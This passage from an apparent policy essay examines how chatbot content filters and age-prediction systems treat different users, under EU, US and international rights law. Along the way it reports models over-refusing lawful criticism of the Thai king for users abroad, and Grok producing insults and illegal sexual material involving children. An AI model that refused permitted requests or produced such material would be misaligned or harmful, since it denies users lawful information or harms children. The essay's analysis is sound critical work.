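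Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to give more latitude to someone who asks about maximum doses if there is good evidence that the person is a doctor, but Claude should remember that people sometimes pretend to be one. Even a genuine registration number doesn't show whether a nurse is suicidal, so signs of a crisis should matter more than her verified status. If the provider can check only British and American registers, a nurse in Manila gets the same answers as the general public. Accepting confirmation from her hospital would reduce that problem.

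Looser filters on security help for vetted researchers are easier to justify, because a misused hacking tool usually harms someone other than the user. But the vetting should assess the risk of misuse rather than the applicant's status. A volunteer who maintains free software may need to test the same flaw as an employee of a large security company, so a rule that accepts only company accounts would be hard to defend.

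The provider could instead let anyone test a server they control. The user could prove control by placing a file with a secret code on the server, as website owners already do for search engines. This would work well for a scan that the provider runs itself and can limit to that server, but badly for a finished attack program, which the user could copy and run against anyone. For such programs, the provider has to assess the person as well as the request.

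### A religious school that blocks gay and lesbian topics

Suppose a religious school sets up a homework assistant and tells it not to discuss gay or lesbian topics. Two pupils have to write about their families. The assistant helps the one with a mother and a father but refuses to help the one with two mothers. The pupils have the same homework, so their situations are comparable, and the only relevant difference is their parents' sexual orientation.

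It may not matter that the pupil isn't gay. In *CHEZ* the Court relied partly on *Coleman* (2008), which protected a mother against discrimination at work because of her son's disability. But the EU directives protect sexual orientation only at work, so the pupil would have to rely on national law. A gay teacher who has to use the assistant has a better claim.

The school has a legitimate aim. Religious schools exist partly to teach a faith, and the European Convention requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in education. This can justify an assistant that explains the school's doctrine on marriage. It much less clearly justifies one that refuses to discuss the Nazi persecution of gay men in a history lesson, or to advise a pupil whose classmates are bullying her. The assistant could present the doctrine as the school's own teaching and still help with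 these requests.

State schools have less freedom than private ones. In 2012 a federal court ordered Camdenton, a public school district in Missouri, to stop using a web filter that blocked websites supportive of gay people but allowed ones that condemned homosexuality. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Lithuania had violated a writer's freedom of expression when the authorities temporarily stopped distribution of her book of fairy tales, which included same-sex couples, and then had it labelled as harmful to children under 14. Neither ruling directly binds a private religious school, although *Macatė* would help a pupil argue that a European state should protect her.

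The provider also chooses which filter categories to offer schools. OpenAI's red-line principles rule out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", but it isn't clear that one school's homework assistant would count. A provider could offer a category for sexual content in general, which would treat a story about two boys the same as a story about a boy and a girl. It shouldn't offer a ready-made category for gay and lesbian topics. A school could still write its own instruction to block those topics, but the provider would not be encouraging it.

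### Stricter extremism filters for users who seem to be Muslim

Suppose a provider tries to prevent terrorism by applying a stricter extremism filter to users its software infers to be Muslim. The aim is legitimate, but the rule singles people out by religion, even though a Muslim student and a Christian student who ask about the history of al-Qaeda are in the same situation.

The EU directives on services cover ethnic origin but not religion. However, software can hardly detect religion, so a rule aimed at Muslims would probably rely on Arabic or Turkish names, languages and countries of origin. A court could then treat the rule as ethnic discrimination, especially if the provider defended it with the kind of "common knowledge" that CHEZ relied on. A non-Muslim with an Arabic name could also complain, just as Nikolova could.

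The filter would also miss some of the users it targets and apply to many others. In a hypothetical example, a product has a million users, of whom 50,000 are Muslim. The software correctly identifies 80% of the Muslim users and wrongly labels 5% of the others as Muslim. The stricter filter therefore applies to 87,500 people, more than half of whom are not Muslim.

The rule fails even if we assume, purely for the sake of argument, that 2 in 10,000 Muslim users want help with an attack, compared with 1 in 10,000 other users. There would then be 105 dangerous users, of whom 10 would be Muslim. The stricter filter would cover about 13 of the 105 and leave the other 92 under the ordinary one. It would also restrict more than 87,000 people who have no such intention.

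A rule about behaviour works better because the filter can respond to a request for bomb-making instructions or a violent group's recruitment material whoever sends it, and so covers all 105. If the stricter filter is better at recognising such requests, the provider should use it for everyone. If it is stricter only because it blocks more harmless questions about Islam, the provider shouldn't apply it to Muslims either.

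### Criticism of a king

Thai law punishes insulting the king with three to fifteen years in prison. A provider that operates in Thailand could refuse requests to criticize him from users anywhere in the world, refuse them only from users in Thailand, or resist the law. The Oversight Board found that some models refused such requests even when they came from Australia.

Refusing everywhere to generate content that Thai law prohibits is the simplest choice but the hardest to justify, because it applies Thai law in countries whose voters and courts never accepted it. The Oversight Board describes a less restrictive method that social media companies have used, geo-blocking, which hides a post only in the country that prohibits it.

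Restricting content in only one country is harder with a chatbot than with a site that hosts posts, because there is no finished post to hide. The filter has to predict which new sentences would be illegal. The restriction also has to stay separate from the model's general training, since a model trained never to criticise the Thai king will refuse to do so for users in Brisbane too. The provider could run a check only on requests from Thailand. The check should cover only what Thai law forbids, so a user in Bangkok could still criticise the prime minister or ask what the law prohibits.

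The rule should depend on users' location rather than their identity. The filter would block the flyer for an Australian tourist in Bangkok but not for a Thai student in Brisbane. If the provider blocked everyone who writes in Thai, the student could argue, as Nikolova did, that a rule that appears to concern something else actually targets an ethnic group.

Geo-blocking still restricts people in Thailand, and the law behind it fails the third question. The United Nations Human Rights Committee has said that laws penalising criticism of authority are incompatible with the treaty that protects freedom of expression. The provider's only justification is that it wants to protect its local staff and keep the rest of the service available, which is a serious reason but doesn't make the law legitimate. The Oversight Board cites Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles, under which companies facing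 conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour internationally recognised human rights.

A company can comply with a government's demand within that country and still contest it. In August 2020 Facebook blocked a group with more than a million members that discussed the Thai monarchy, but only within Thailand, and said it would challenge the government's demand in court. Openly defying a government is riskier for users. Turkey blocked all of Twitter in March 2014 after accusing it of ignoring court orders. Users regained access about two weeks later, after the Constitutional Court ruled that the ban violated freedom of expression.

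Turkey has since applied similar pressure to a chatbot. In July 2025 Grok answered users on X with vulgar insults about President Erdoğan, and an Ankara court ordered a block on some of its posts, about fifty according to news reports. Insulting the president is punishable in Turkey by up to four years in prison. Because Grok's answers were public posts, X could hide them in Turkey much as it hides posts by people. But hiding old posts doesn't stop Grok from writing new insults, and private conversations contain no public posts that a court could list in a blocking order. To prevent further insults, xAI would have to filter Grok's answers in advance, and a cautious filter would probably block ordinary criticism of Erdoğan as well.

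In the Oversight Board's later test, Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks. This is some evidence that a dispute of this kind in one country need not affect users elsewhere. But the model tested may not have been the version that answers users on X, and the test didn't cover what people in Turkey receive.

A provider should therefore normally limit the block to the country that demands it, insist on a specific legal order, and challenge that order where the courts are independent enough for the challenge to have a chance. It should refuse outright if a government demands a worldwide block, because it could not comply without also restricting users in other countries.

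Local custom is a weaker reason than local law for varying filter settings between countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists both respecting local laws and reflecting cultural norms and values as ways to make AI locally relevant. A provider can look up a law and ask a court what it means, but people within a country often disagree about its norms, and those who reject the prevailing norms may be the ones who most need the chatbot's help. The red-line principles in OpenAI's 2025 document reflect this difference by not allowing localisation in ChatGPT to override anything above the lowest level of guidelines, except where the law requires it. Under these principles, the model could adopt a more formal tone in a country where people prefer one, but it couldn't refuse to criticise a king just because most of his subjects would disapprove.

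## Stricter settings for minors and the errors of age prediction

Age is the most widely accepted reason for giving people different filter settings. Few parents object when a chatbot gives a 14-year-old a milder answer than it gives them, and most countries set minimum ages for alcohol, gambling and voting. Under the general test for different settings, minors and adults are often not in a comparable situation. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites research on how teenagers differ from adults in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation.

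Restrictions on minors also end at 18, whereas a rule based on race would apply for life. EU employment law reflects this difference by letting employers justify direct discrimination based on age, but not race, if it is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

### What a teenager may ask

Children have their own right to information under the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), which every UN member except the United States has ratified. Article 13 gives children the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, and permits only restrictions that have a basis in law and are necessary for purposes such as public health or the rights of others. Article 17 asks states to ensure that children can get material from diverse sources, especially material that promotes their health, and to encourage guidelines that protect them from harmful material. The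 UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2021 that content controls should keep harmful material from children, not restrict their access to information.

The convention binds states rather than chatbot companies, but it is a useful standard for a teen filter. If a 15-year-old asks what to do after a condom breaks, a refusal could do lasting harm, because emergency contraception works better the sooner someone takes it. The refusal also wouldn't protect the teenager, since the sex has already happened. A provider can restrict erotic stories and still answer this question.

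A 14-year-old who asks how to know whether he is gay, and whether to tell his parents, should get an answer too. The question isn't dangerous, and he may have nobody else to ask. According to Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology, more than half of children who use AI have asked it for advice about their health or body. If the filter blocked his question but allowed a classmate's question about whether to ask a girl out, it would be treating sexual orientation itself as unsuitable for children.

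Self-harm is harder to filter, because a product should refuse some questions about it and answer others. It should not explain how to cut deeper, but a teenager who asks how to clean a wound, how to stop or how to help a friend needs a reply, and a bare refusal may be the worst one. A filter for teenagers therefore has to be judged partly by the help it offers.

The convention also requires states to respect children's "evolving capacities", which means that a 17-year-old should usually have more freedom than a 13-year-old. A single setting for everyone from 13 to 17 doesn't allow for this difference. A setting strict enough for the youngest will probably be too strict for a 17-year-old, who can legally have sex in much of Europe.

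### How ChatGPT identifies minors

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when its owner is active, how usage changes over time and what age the owner has given. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. If the company is unsure or has incomplete information, it applies the safer settings.

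OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced on 18 August that users who state an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, would automatically get a version with more protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes this version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for those accounts, rather than a separate model.

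ChatGPT's version for minors restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards. ChatGPT also shouldn't use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. None of these restrictions covers contraception or coming out, so their scope seems roughly right. However, the list in OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* ends with "other sensitive or age-inappropriate content", which is vague enough to include almost any question about sex.

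Teenagers can't turn off this sensitive-content setting, but a parent with a linked account may be able to. Linked parents can't read the conversations and receive alerts only in limited high-risk situations. This is important for the 14-year-old, who probably wouldn't ask his question if he thought his parents would see it.

Adults whom the system has moved into the teen version get an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can also check in their settings how ChatGPT classifies them, which makes this filter easier to notice than most. To leave the teen version, they verify their age through Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the document. It then stops predicting the user's age.

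The system also mistakes some minors for adults. If it is about to remove a minor's protections too early, OpenAI tells the minor to start age verification, but a 15-year-old who has just gained access to the adult settings has little reason to do so.

### The adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would start writing erotica for verified adults in December. He hadn't warned the staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Altman defended the plan by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". The company told Fortune (2025) that it would default to the under-18 experience if it could not confidently confirm someone's age, and would give adults ways to prove theirs.

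OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. Its members expected minors to get around the protections and users to become emotionally dependent, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Employees raised concerns about compulsive use and increasingly extreme content. The company also struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of abuse.

OpenAI postponed the launch of its adult mode in early March and put the project on hold indefinitely later that month, The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports, citing the *Financial Times*. The company wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, and investors thought the risks outweighed the likely rewards. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* adds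 that investors had been alarmed when Grok generated illegal sexual material involving children. The adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Both sides of the debate about age checks can cite this episode. Adults lost access to lawful fiction partly because OpenAI couldn't reliably tell who was a child, so better checks might have given them more freedom. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited adults to reading what was fit for children, and a company that can't tell adults from children may voluntarily impose a similar limit. But age was not the only objection, because an adviser also worried about emotional dependence in adults, which even a perfect age check would not have addressed.

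### Twelve million minors and an unknown number of adults

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that error rate applied to all of those minors, about 12 million would get adult settings.

This is a rough estimate. Teenagers who give their real age when they sign up get extra protections without any prediction, so the 12% may not apply to them. OpenAI may also have improved the system since. And the total doesn't show how old the 12 million are. A model that predicts age from behaviour should be least accurate at separating 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, and mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult does much less harm than mistaking a 13-year-old for one.

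The number of adults with teen settings depends on a second error rate, the share of adults whom the system mistakes for minors. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published this rate, and its help page says only that age prediction is not perfect. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers ended up with teen settings, which is evidence that the error happens but not enough to estimate how often.

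The second rate matters a lot because adults far outnumber minors. OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users in September 2026. The table shows what would happen with exactly 1 billion users, 100 million of them under 18, under three invented pairs of error rates. The first two pairs keep the reported 12%.

| Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors | Minors with adult settings | Adults with teen settings |
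|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 12 million | 9 million |
| 12% | 5% | 12 million | 45 million |
| 5% | 10% | 5 million | 90 million |

In the last row, OpenAI has made the system more cautious. It protects 7 million more minors than in the second row but also restricts 45 million more adults, or more than six for each additional minor. Nearly half the people with teen settings would then be adults.

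Verification would reduce these numbers, but it would require adults to submit a selfie or a document. If two thirds of the 45 million adults in the second row verified their age, 30 million would have submitted one and 15 million would still have teen settings. A provider that reported only how many adults were still restricted would leave out most of the adults affected.

OpenAI could estimate the second rate by inviting a random sample of users to verify their age and comparing the results with its predictions. It would have to adjust for people who declined to verify. Counting only the adults who complain would not be enough, since many people with teen settings may never ask for anything those settings restrict.

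The harm from these errors depends on how much the two sets of settings differ. An adult who gets the teen version by mistake loses little if it blocks only sexual roleplay and gore, but if it also blocks questions about contraception, the mistake restricts their access to information. An adult mode would make the opposite error, treating minors as adults, more serious, because 12 million minors could then get erotica as well as franker answers. It would help if everyone had to verify their age before using that mode, as the promise of erotica for "verified adults" seemed to imply.

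### Common Sense Media's test

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. For one part of the test, staff spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, hinting that they were children by mentioning things such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its answers, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

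OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals rather than a user's stated age alone, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. In the meantime it gives users some added protections, though weaker ones than in the teen version (Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*). The week-long test shows that a child can spend at least a week with the wrong settings, but not that the system would still have failed after two. OpenAI had also promised in its announcement to place people in the teen version automatically if they stated an age between 13 and 17, which many parents would take to include stating it in a chat.

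A user who appears to say they are 13 may be a novelist writing in a child's voice or a mother pasting in her daughter's question. But when somebody says repeatedly and in their own name that they are 13, OpenAI could apply the teen settings at once and let an adult reverse the decision. This would briefly restrict a few novelists, which seems better than leaving children unprotected for two weeks.

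The institute also repeated its earlier tests on accounts registered to teenagers. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. But when clinical reviewers thought a prompt warranted a crisis resource, it named a hotline in only 23% of its answers, down from 33% before the launch. The share of answers that pointed users to a particular kind of doctor or therapist also fell, from 68% to 58%.

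Whether the drop in hotline mentions is meaningful depends on how many prompts the reviewers had flagged. With 100 in each round, a fall from 33% to 23% could easily be due to chance, but with 500 it almost certainly would not be. OpenAI said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI's increase may include hotline numbers that the app shows beside the answer, and it may partly reflect more conversations about self-harm. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing how often it shows a hotline in conversations that warrant one.

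Testers posing as teenagers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but the parents' accounts received no alert. The four alerts that did arrive were all for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI objected that much of this testing happened before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Fowler replied that the failures continued well beyond that period.

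Common Sense Media called ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and wanted OpenAI to restrict it to adults until the company had fixed the protections. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that the group receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, so it seems unlikely to be biased against OpenAI. The failures the group found are a strong argument for fixing the alerts but a weaker one for excluding everyone under 18, because a ban would also deny teenagers the answer about the broken condom, and those who lied about their age to get around the ban would get the adult version.

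### Declaration, prediction and documents

The simplest way to establish someone's age is to ask. Self-declaration costs almost nothing, and people can read anonymously because nobody checks the date of birth they enter. It rarely restricts adults, since few pretend to be children. But children can easily lie, and *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) argues that ticking a box isn't enough for chatbots.

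Age prediction can catch some of the children who lie about their age, without asking most users for anything. But it mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults, and it requires the provider to connect a person's conversations over time and draw conclusions from them. That is hard to reconcile with anonymous reading, even if nobody knows the user's name. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. A teacher preparing lessons for 13-year-olds could look like a pupil, as could an adult with a learning disability who writes in short, simple sentences.

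A selfie is quicker than a document, but software can only estimate age from a face. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such programs in 2024, even good ones were wrong by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to recognise most 40-year-olds as adults but not to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so young adults are the most likely to have to show a document as well.

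An identity document is the most reliable proof of age, especially if the checker compares its photograph with a live selfie to stop a teenager from using a brother's passport. It also intrudes most on privacy and excludes adults who have no valid document. Discord, a chat service, said in October 2025 that a breach at a contractor may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. The NYU Stern Center also worries about smaller chatbot companies, which have less money than OpenAI and more reason to use the data for advertising.

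An outside checker reduces the damage to anonymity because the chatbot company doesn't need to see the document. The checker could send only a yes or no, since OpenAI doesn't need an adult's date of birth to remove teen settings. The European Commission has developed a design for an app that proves only that its user is over 18. Even then, users have to trust that nobody will link the check to the questions they later ask the chatbot.

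A sensible provider would combine these methods, as OpenAI mostly does. The provider can ask all users their age, use prediction to catch likely lies, and request a selfie or document only from adults who want to correct a mistake about their age or use something unsuitable for children.

### What American courts allow

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Adults have a constitutional right to see much of this material, but minors don't. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, held that the law burdened adults only incidentally, so it didn't have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Under the more lenient test, the law had to serve an important interest without burdening substantially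 more speech than necessary.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by two colleagues. She argued that a law should face strict scrutiny if it targets protected speech for its content and makes adults identify themselves before they can see it. Kagan accepted that protecting children was a compelling aim and that the Texas law might survive this test, but she wanted the state to show that it couldn't achieve that aim with less of a burden on adults.

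*Paxton* would help a state defend a law requiring age checks for an erotic chatbot, but it would help much less with a law requiring them for all of ChatGPT, because most of what ChatGPT writes is lawful for minors too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors and confirmed that minors have substantial free-speech rights.

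On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, partly reversed an order blocking California's online safety law for children. The law requires companies to estimate the ages of child users or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. The court found that NetChoice, the technology trade association that had won the order, had not shown it would probably win its challenge to the age estimation requirement (Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026)). The judges relied on the evidence available so far and considered whether the requirement was unconstitutional in general, so a company could still challenge a particular use of it.

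In June the Sixth Circuit went further and allowed an Ohio law that requires parental consent before children can use social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, treat the ruling as proof that age checks are spreading beyond pornography, as they had warned after *Paxton*. But the court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the law because it thought Ohio had better evidence of harm than California had offered in *Brown*. Masnick and Gellis have a stronger point about that evidence, because the court relied on a Surgeon General's report which states that it doesn't prove social media causes the harm. The report also describes social media as a lifeline for some gay and transgender teenagers.

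These rulings concern laws, and OpenAI was free to introduce age prediction without any of them.

### Article 28 and the laws on companion chatbots

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. It does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 nevertheless recommend age verification for high-risk services such as pornography and gambling, and allow age estimation for some lower risks. They reject self-declaration as unreliable. Under the guidelines, any method should be accurate, unintrusive and non-discriminatory, and users should be able to challenge a wrong result.

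Article 28 applies to online platforms, so it covers X and arguably Grok as a feature of X. It does not directly cover ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a search engine. However, the risk duties that come with that designation include age verification and parental controls as possible measures. The guidelines are therefore a good indication of what the Commission would expect, even though OpenAI could correctly say that they were written for a different kind of service.

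Lawmakers have also begun to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, after lawsuits such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Its limits on sexually explicit material apply only to known minors. New York's law covers users of all ages and requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't a person. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 go further by requiring age checks for companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material.

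New York's approach avoids the problem of age prediction because a reminder does adults little harm. California's avoids mandatory age checks for adults, but an operator that never tries to learn users' ages will know of fewer minors and so have fewer duties. It is also unclear what counts as knowing. If a user tells a companion chatbot that she is 13 and it replies with advice for 13-year-olds, the operator should not be able to claim it didn't know her age merely because its age prediction model hasn't finished estimating it.

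### How much of a burden on adults is too much

Supporters of age checks compare them to showing identification in a bar, which adults accept because it takes a few seconds and keeps alcohol from children. An online check can be nearly as quick. Without one, a chatbot may have to give everyone the same settings, either restricting adults or treating teenagers as adults. OpenAI called its plans a "privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy tradeoff, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

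Critics answer that a bartender glances at a licence and hands it back, whereas an online check can leave a record. People also tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a bartender. A woman who wants to ask about an abortion, or a man who thinks he may be an alcoholic, might not ask if the service first required a passport. Fear of a record can stop people from seeking information even if the company deletes every document.

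Each argument is convincing for a different kind of content. An adult who has to verify their age before starting an explicit roleplay bears a real but limited burden, and can still use the chatbot for everything else. Requiring age verification to use a general-purpose chatbot at all is much harder to justify, because it also restricts access to information that even a child has a right to seek.

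In most places, someone whom OpenAI misclassifies can refuse verification and keep using ChatGPT with teen settings. That burden is tolerable as long as those settings stay narrow. But according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, the law in some places requires users to verify their age before they can continue to use the service. In Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document. An Italian adult who just wants to ask about contraception without showing anyone her face can't decline the check and settle for the teen settings.

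## How filter choices should be justified, recorded and explained to users

A provider should be able to explain why its chatbot requires a passport before discussing contraception, or why it blocks a protest flyer. EU law requires some companies to examine and record how their products affect fundamental rights, but it does much less for users whose requests are blocked.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

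The DSA's most demanding documentation rules apply to very large platforms and search engines, a group that has included ChatGPT since August 2026. Article 34 (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires these services to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover harm to freedom of expression and non-discrimination, so it includes a rights assessment, which is a written examination of how a product affects fundamental rights and what the company does about it.

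The article lists content moderation systems among the factors that can influence the risks, so OpenAI has to consider the harm its filters cause as well as the harm they prevent. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission or the national regulator on request. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* interprets the designation as covering only search. If that is correct, the assessment could still leave out many refusals.

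Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they find, and to pay particular attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights. If OpenAI found that people used ChatGPT to write hateful posts and responded with a stricter filter, it would have to consider how many harmless posts the filter would block.

Article 37 also requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors' fee can't depend on the result, and they can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Their opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is either of the last two, the company must explain within a month how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or why it won't.

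Article 42 requires OpenAI to publish the risk assessment, the measures and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. Its first assessment is due around the turn of the year, but the public may not see it until spring 2028 if the auditors take a full year.

The rules on error rates have two gaps. Article 15 requires all but the smallest intermediaries to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But like Article 14, it concerns information that users provide, so it may not cover a filter on answers. And only very large platforms, not search engines, have to break the figures down by language. OpenAI must consider linguistic differences in its risk assessment, but if its filter blocks harmless Maltese text six times as often as harmless English text, it doesn't have to publish that.

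The Commission punishes bad risk assessments, but slowly. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, about two years after designating the company, according to PPC Land.

### Duties under the AI Act

*When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Burges Salmon, warns that the duties in the DSA do not correspond neatly to those in the AI Act, which mostly concern the model rather than the service built on it.

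Providers of general-purpose models generally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and inform the companies that build on their models. The EU's code of practice supplies a form for this that covers matters such as the model's design, training and permitted uses. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining which systemic risks they examined, how they reduced them and why they think the model is safe enough to release. They have to publish only a summary of this report, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

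A safety report should cover a filter against biological weapons in detail, because signatories must always examine that danger. It might not mention a filter against hate speech unless the company has decided that hateful output is a systemic risk.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires something closer to a rights assessment, but from few organisations. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI systems, and to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe who could suffer harm, how people will supervise it and what happens if something goes wrong. A benefits office that uses AI to assess claims would have to do this, but a city whose chatbot answers questions about swimming pools would not, because such a chatbot isn't normally high-risk. The article also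 doesn't apply to OpenAI merely because it offers ChatGPT to the public.

### HUDERIA and the auditable trail

HUDERIA, which a Council of Europe committee adopted in November 2024, is a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is voluntary, but it suits filters better than either EU law does.

The provider first considers who will use the system, what could go wrong and whether to build it at all. It then consults the people the system may affect. For a hate-speech filter, these include people who suffer abuse and people whose harmless messages the filter may block. The two often belong to the same groups. Next, the provider rates each possible harm by its seriousness, the number of people affected, how hard it is to undo and how likely it is. Finally, the provider plans how to avoid or reduce the harms and what to offer anyone still harmed.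 It repeats these steps when the system or its use changes.

The Council of Europe's guidance note on generative AI describes HUDERIA as a solid basis for assessing effects on freedom of expression. Paragraph 91 asks for a "documented and auditable trail" that covers the system's purpose, the justification for its safeguards, the choice of data and model, and the consultation of those affected. It also calls on states and companies to check, before using protective measures, whether they restrict expression too much. This second request is more useful for filters, because a company can easily assess at length what its chatbot might do wrong, list a filter as the solution, and never test what the filter does to harmless requests.

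Discrimination is largely outside the note's scope, so a provider that followed only the note might record how many harmless messages its filter blocks but not who sent them.

### A model record for one filter

An auditable trail could be a short record for each filter. The example below is for a hate speech filter in a public chatbot. The provider and all the figures are invented. The chatbot drafts 10 million answers a month in English, German and Turkish, and 5,000 of them break the provider's rule.

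| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | The chatbot does not write text that dehumanises people, or calls for violence against them or their exclusion, because of race, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation or gender identity. It may quote and analyse such text, write hateful characters in fiction, use reclaimed slurs and criticise any religion or government. |
| Aim | To protect people from incitement and harassment. |
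| Legal basis | Section 4 of the terms of use. Some of this text is also criminal, for example under section 130 of the German Criminal Code. The rest is lawful but harmful. |
| Alternatives rejected | A list of banned words: blocks quotations and reclaimed slurs. A warning: does not stop users from posting the text. Training the model without a separate filter: misses 35% of hateful answers. A second check on every block: delays the answer by four seconds. |
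| Threshold and reason | 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would block 60 more permitted answers for each additional hateful one. |
| Error rates | Permitted answers blocked: 0.08%. Hateful answers missed: 16%. Separate figures for each language and group. |
| Differences between users | Vetted moderation teams may generate examples for testing. Business customers may tighten the filter but not loosen it. No setting depends on inferred traits. |
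| Sign-off | The head of safety and the head of rights compliance, who does not report to the product team. 1 October 2026. |
| Review date | 1 April 2027, or earlier if the model changes. |
| Conditions for withdrawal | In any language where the false-block rate exceeds 0.25% for two months in a row, a second check replaces automatic blocking. The same applies to text about any group with more than three times the rate for text that mentions no group. |

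The first four rows follow the proportionality test. The provider also needs to justify the threshold, which it can do by comparing it with the alternatives on either side. At 0.9, the filter would block 3,000 hateful answers and 4,998 permitted ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 blocks another 1,200 hateful answers and 2,998 permitted ones, or about 2.5 permitted answers for each hateful one. Lowering it again to 0.7 would block only 200 more hateful answers but 11,994 more permitted ones. Readers who think 2.5 is already too many can still see what the provider accepted.

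The overall error rates hide a problem with Turkish:

| Language | Permitted answers | Permitted answers blocked | False-block rate | Hateful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.05% | 360 of 3,000 (12%) |
| German | 3,000,000 | 2,100 | 0.07% | 240 of 1,500 (16%) |
| Turkish | 995,000 | 2,896 | 0.29% | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Turkish accounts for a tenth of the answers but more than a third of the wrongful blocks. The filter blocks 3,196 Turkish answers a month, and nine out of ten are harmless. The Turkish rate is above the limit in the last row of the record. If it stays above the limit for a second month, the provider must turn off automatic blocking for Turkish answers. Without that condition, the manager who signed the record could have pointed to the overall rate of 0.08% and done nothing.

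To check whether a filter treats groups differently, the provider could test it on permitted texts that mention each group. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.15% of texts about gay people and 0.06% of texts that mention no group, 5,000 texts of each kind would be too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference, but 50,000 would be enough. The provider should also test messages written by volunteers from each group, since a filter can disadvantage a group's members even when their messages don't mention the group.

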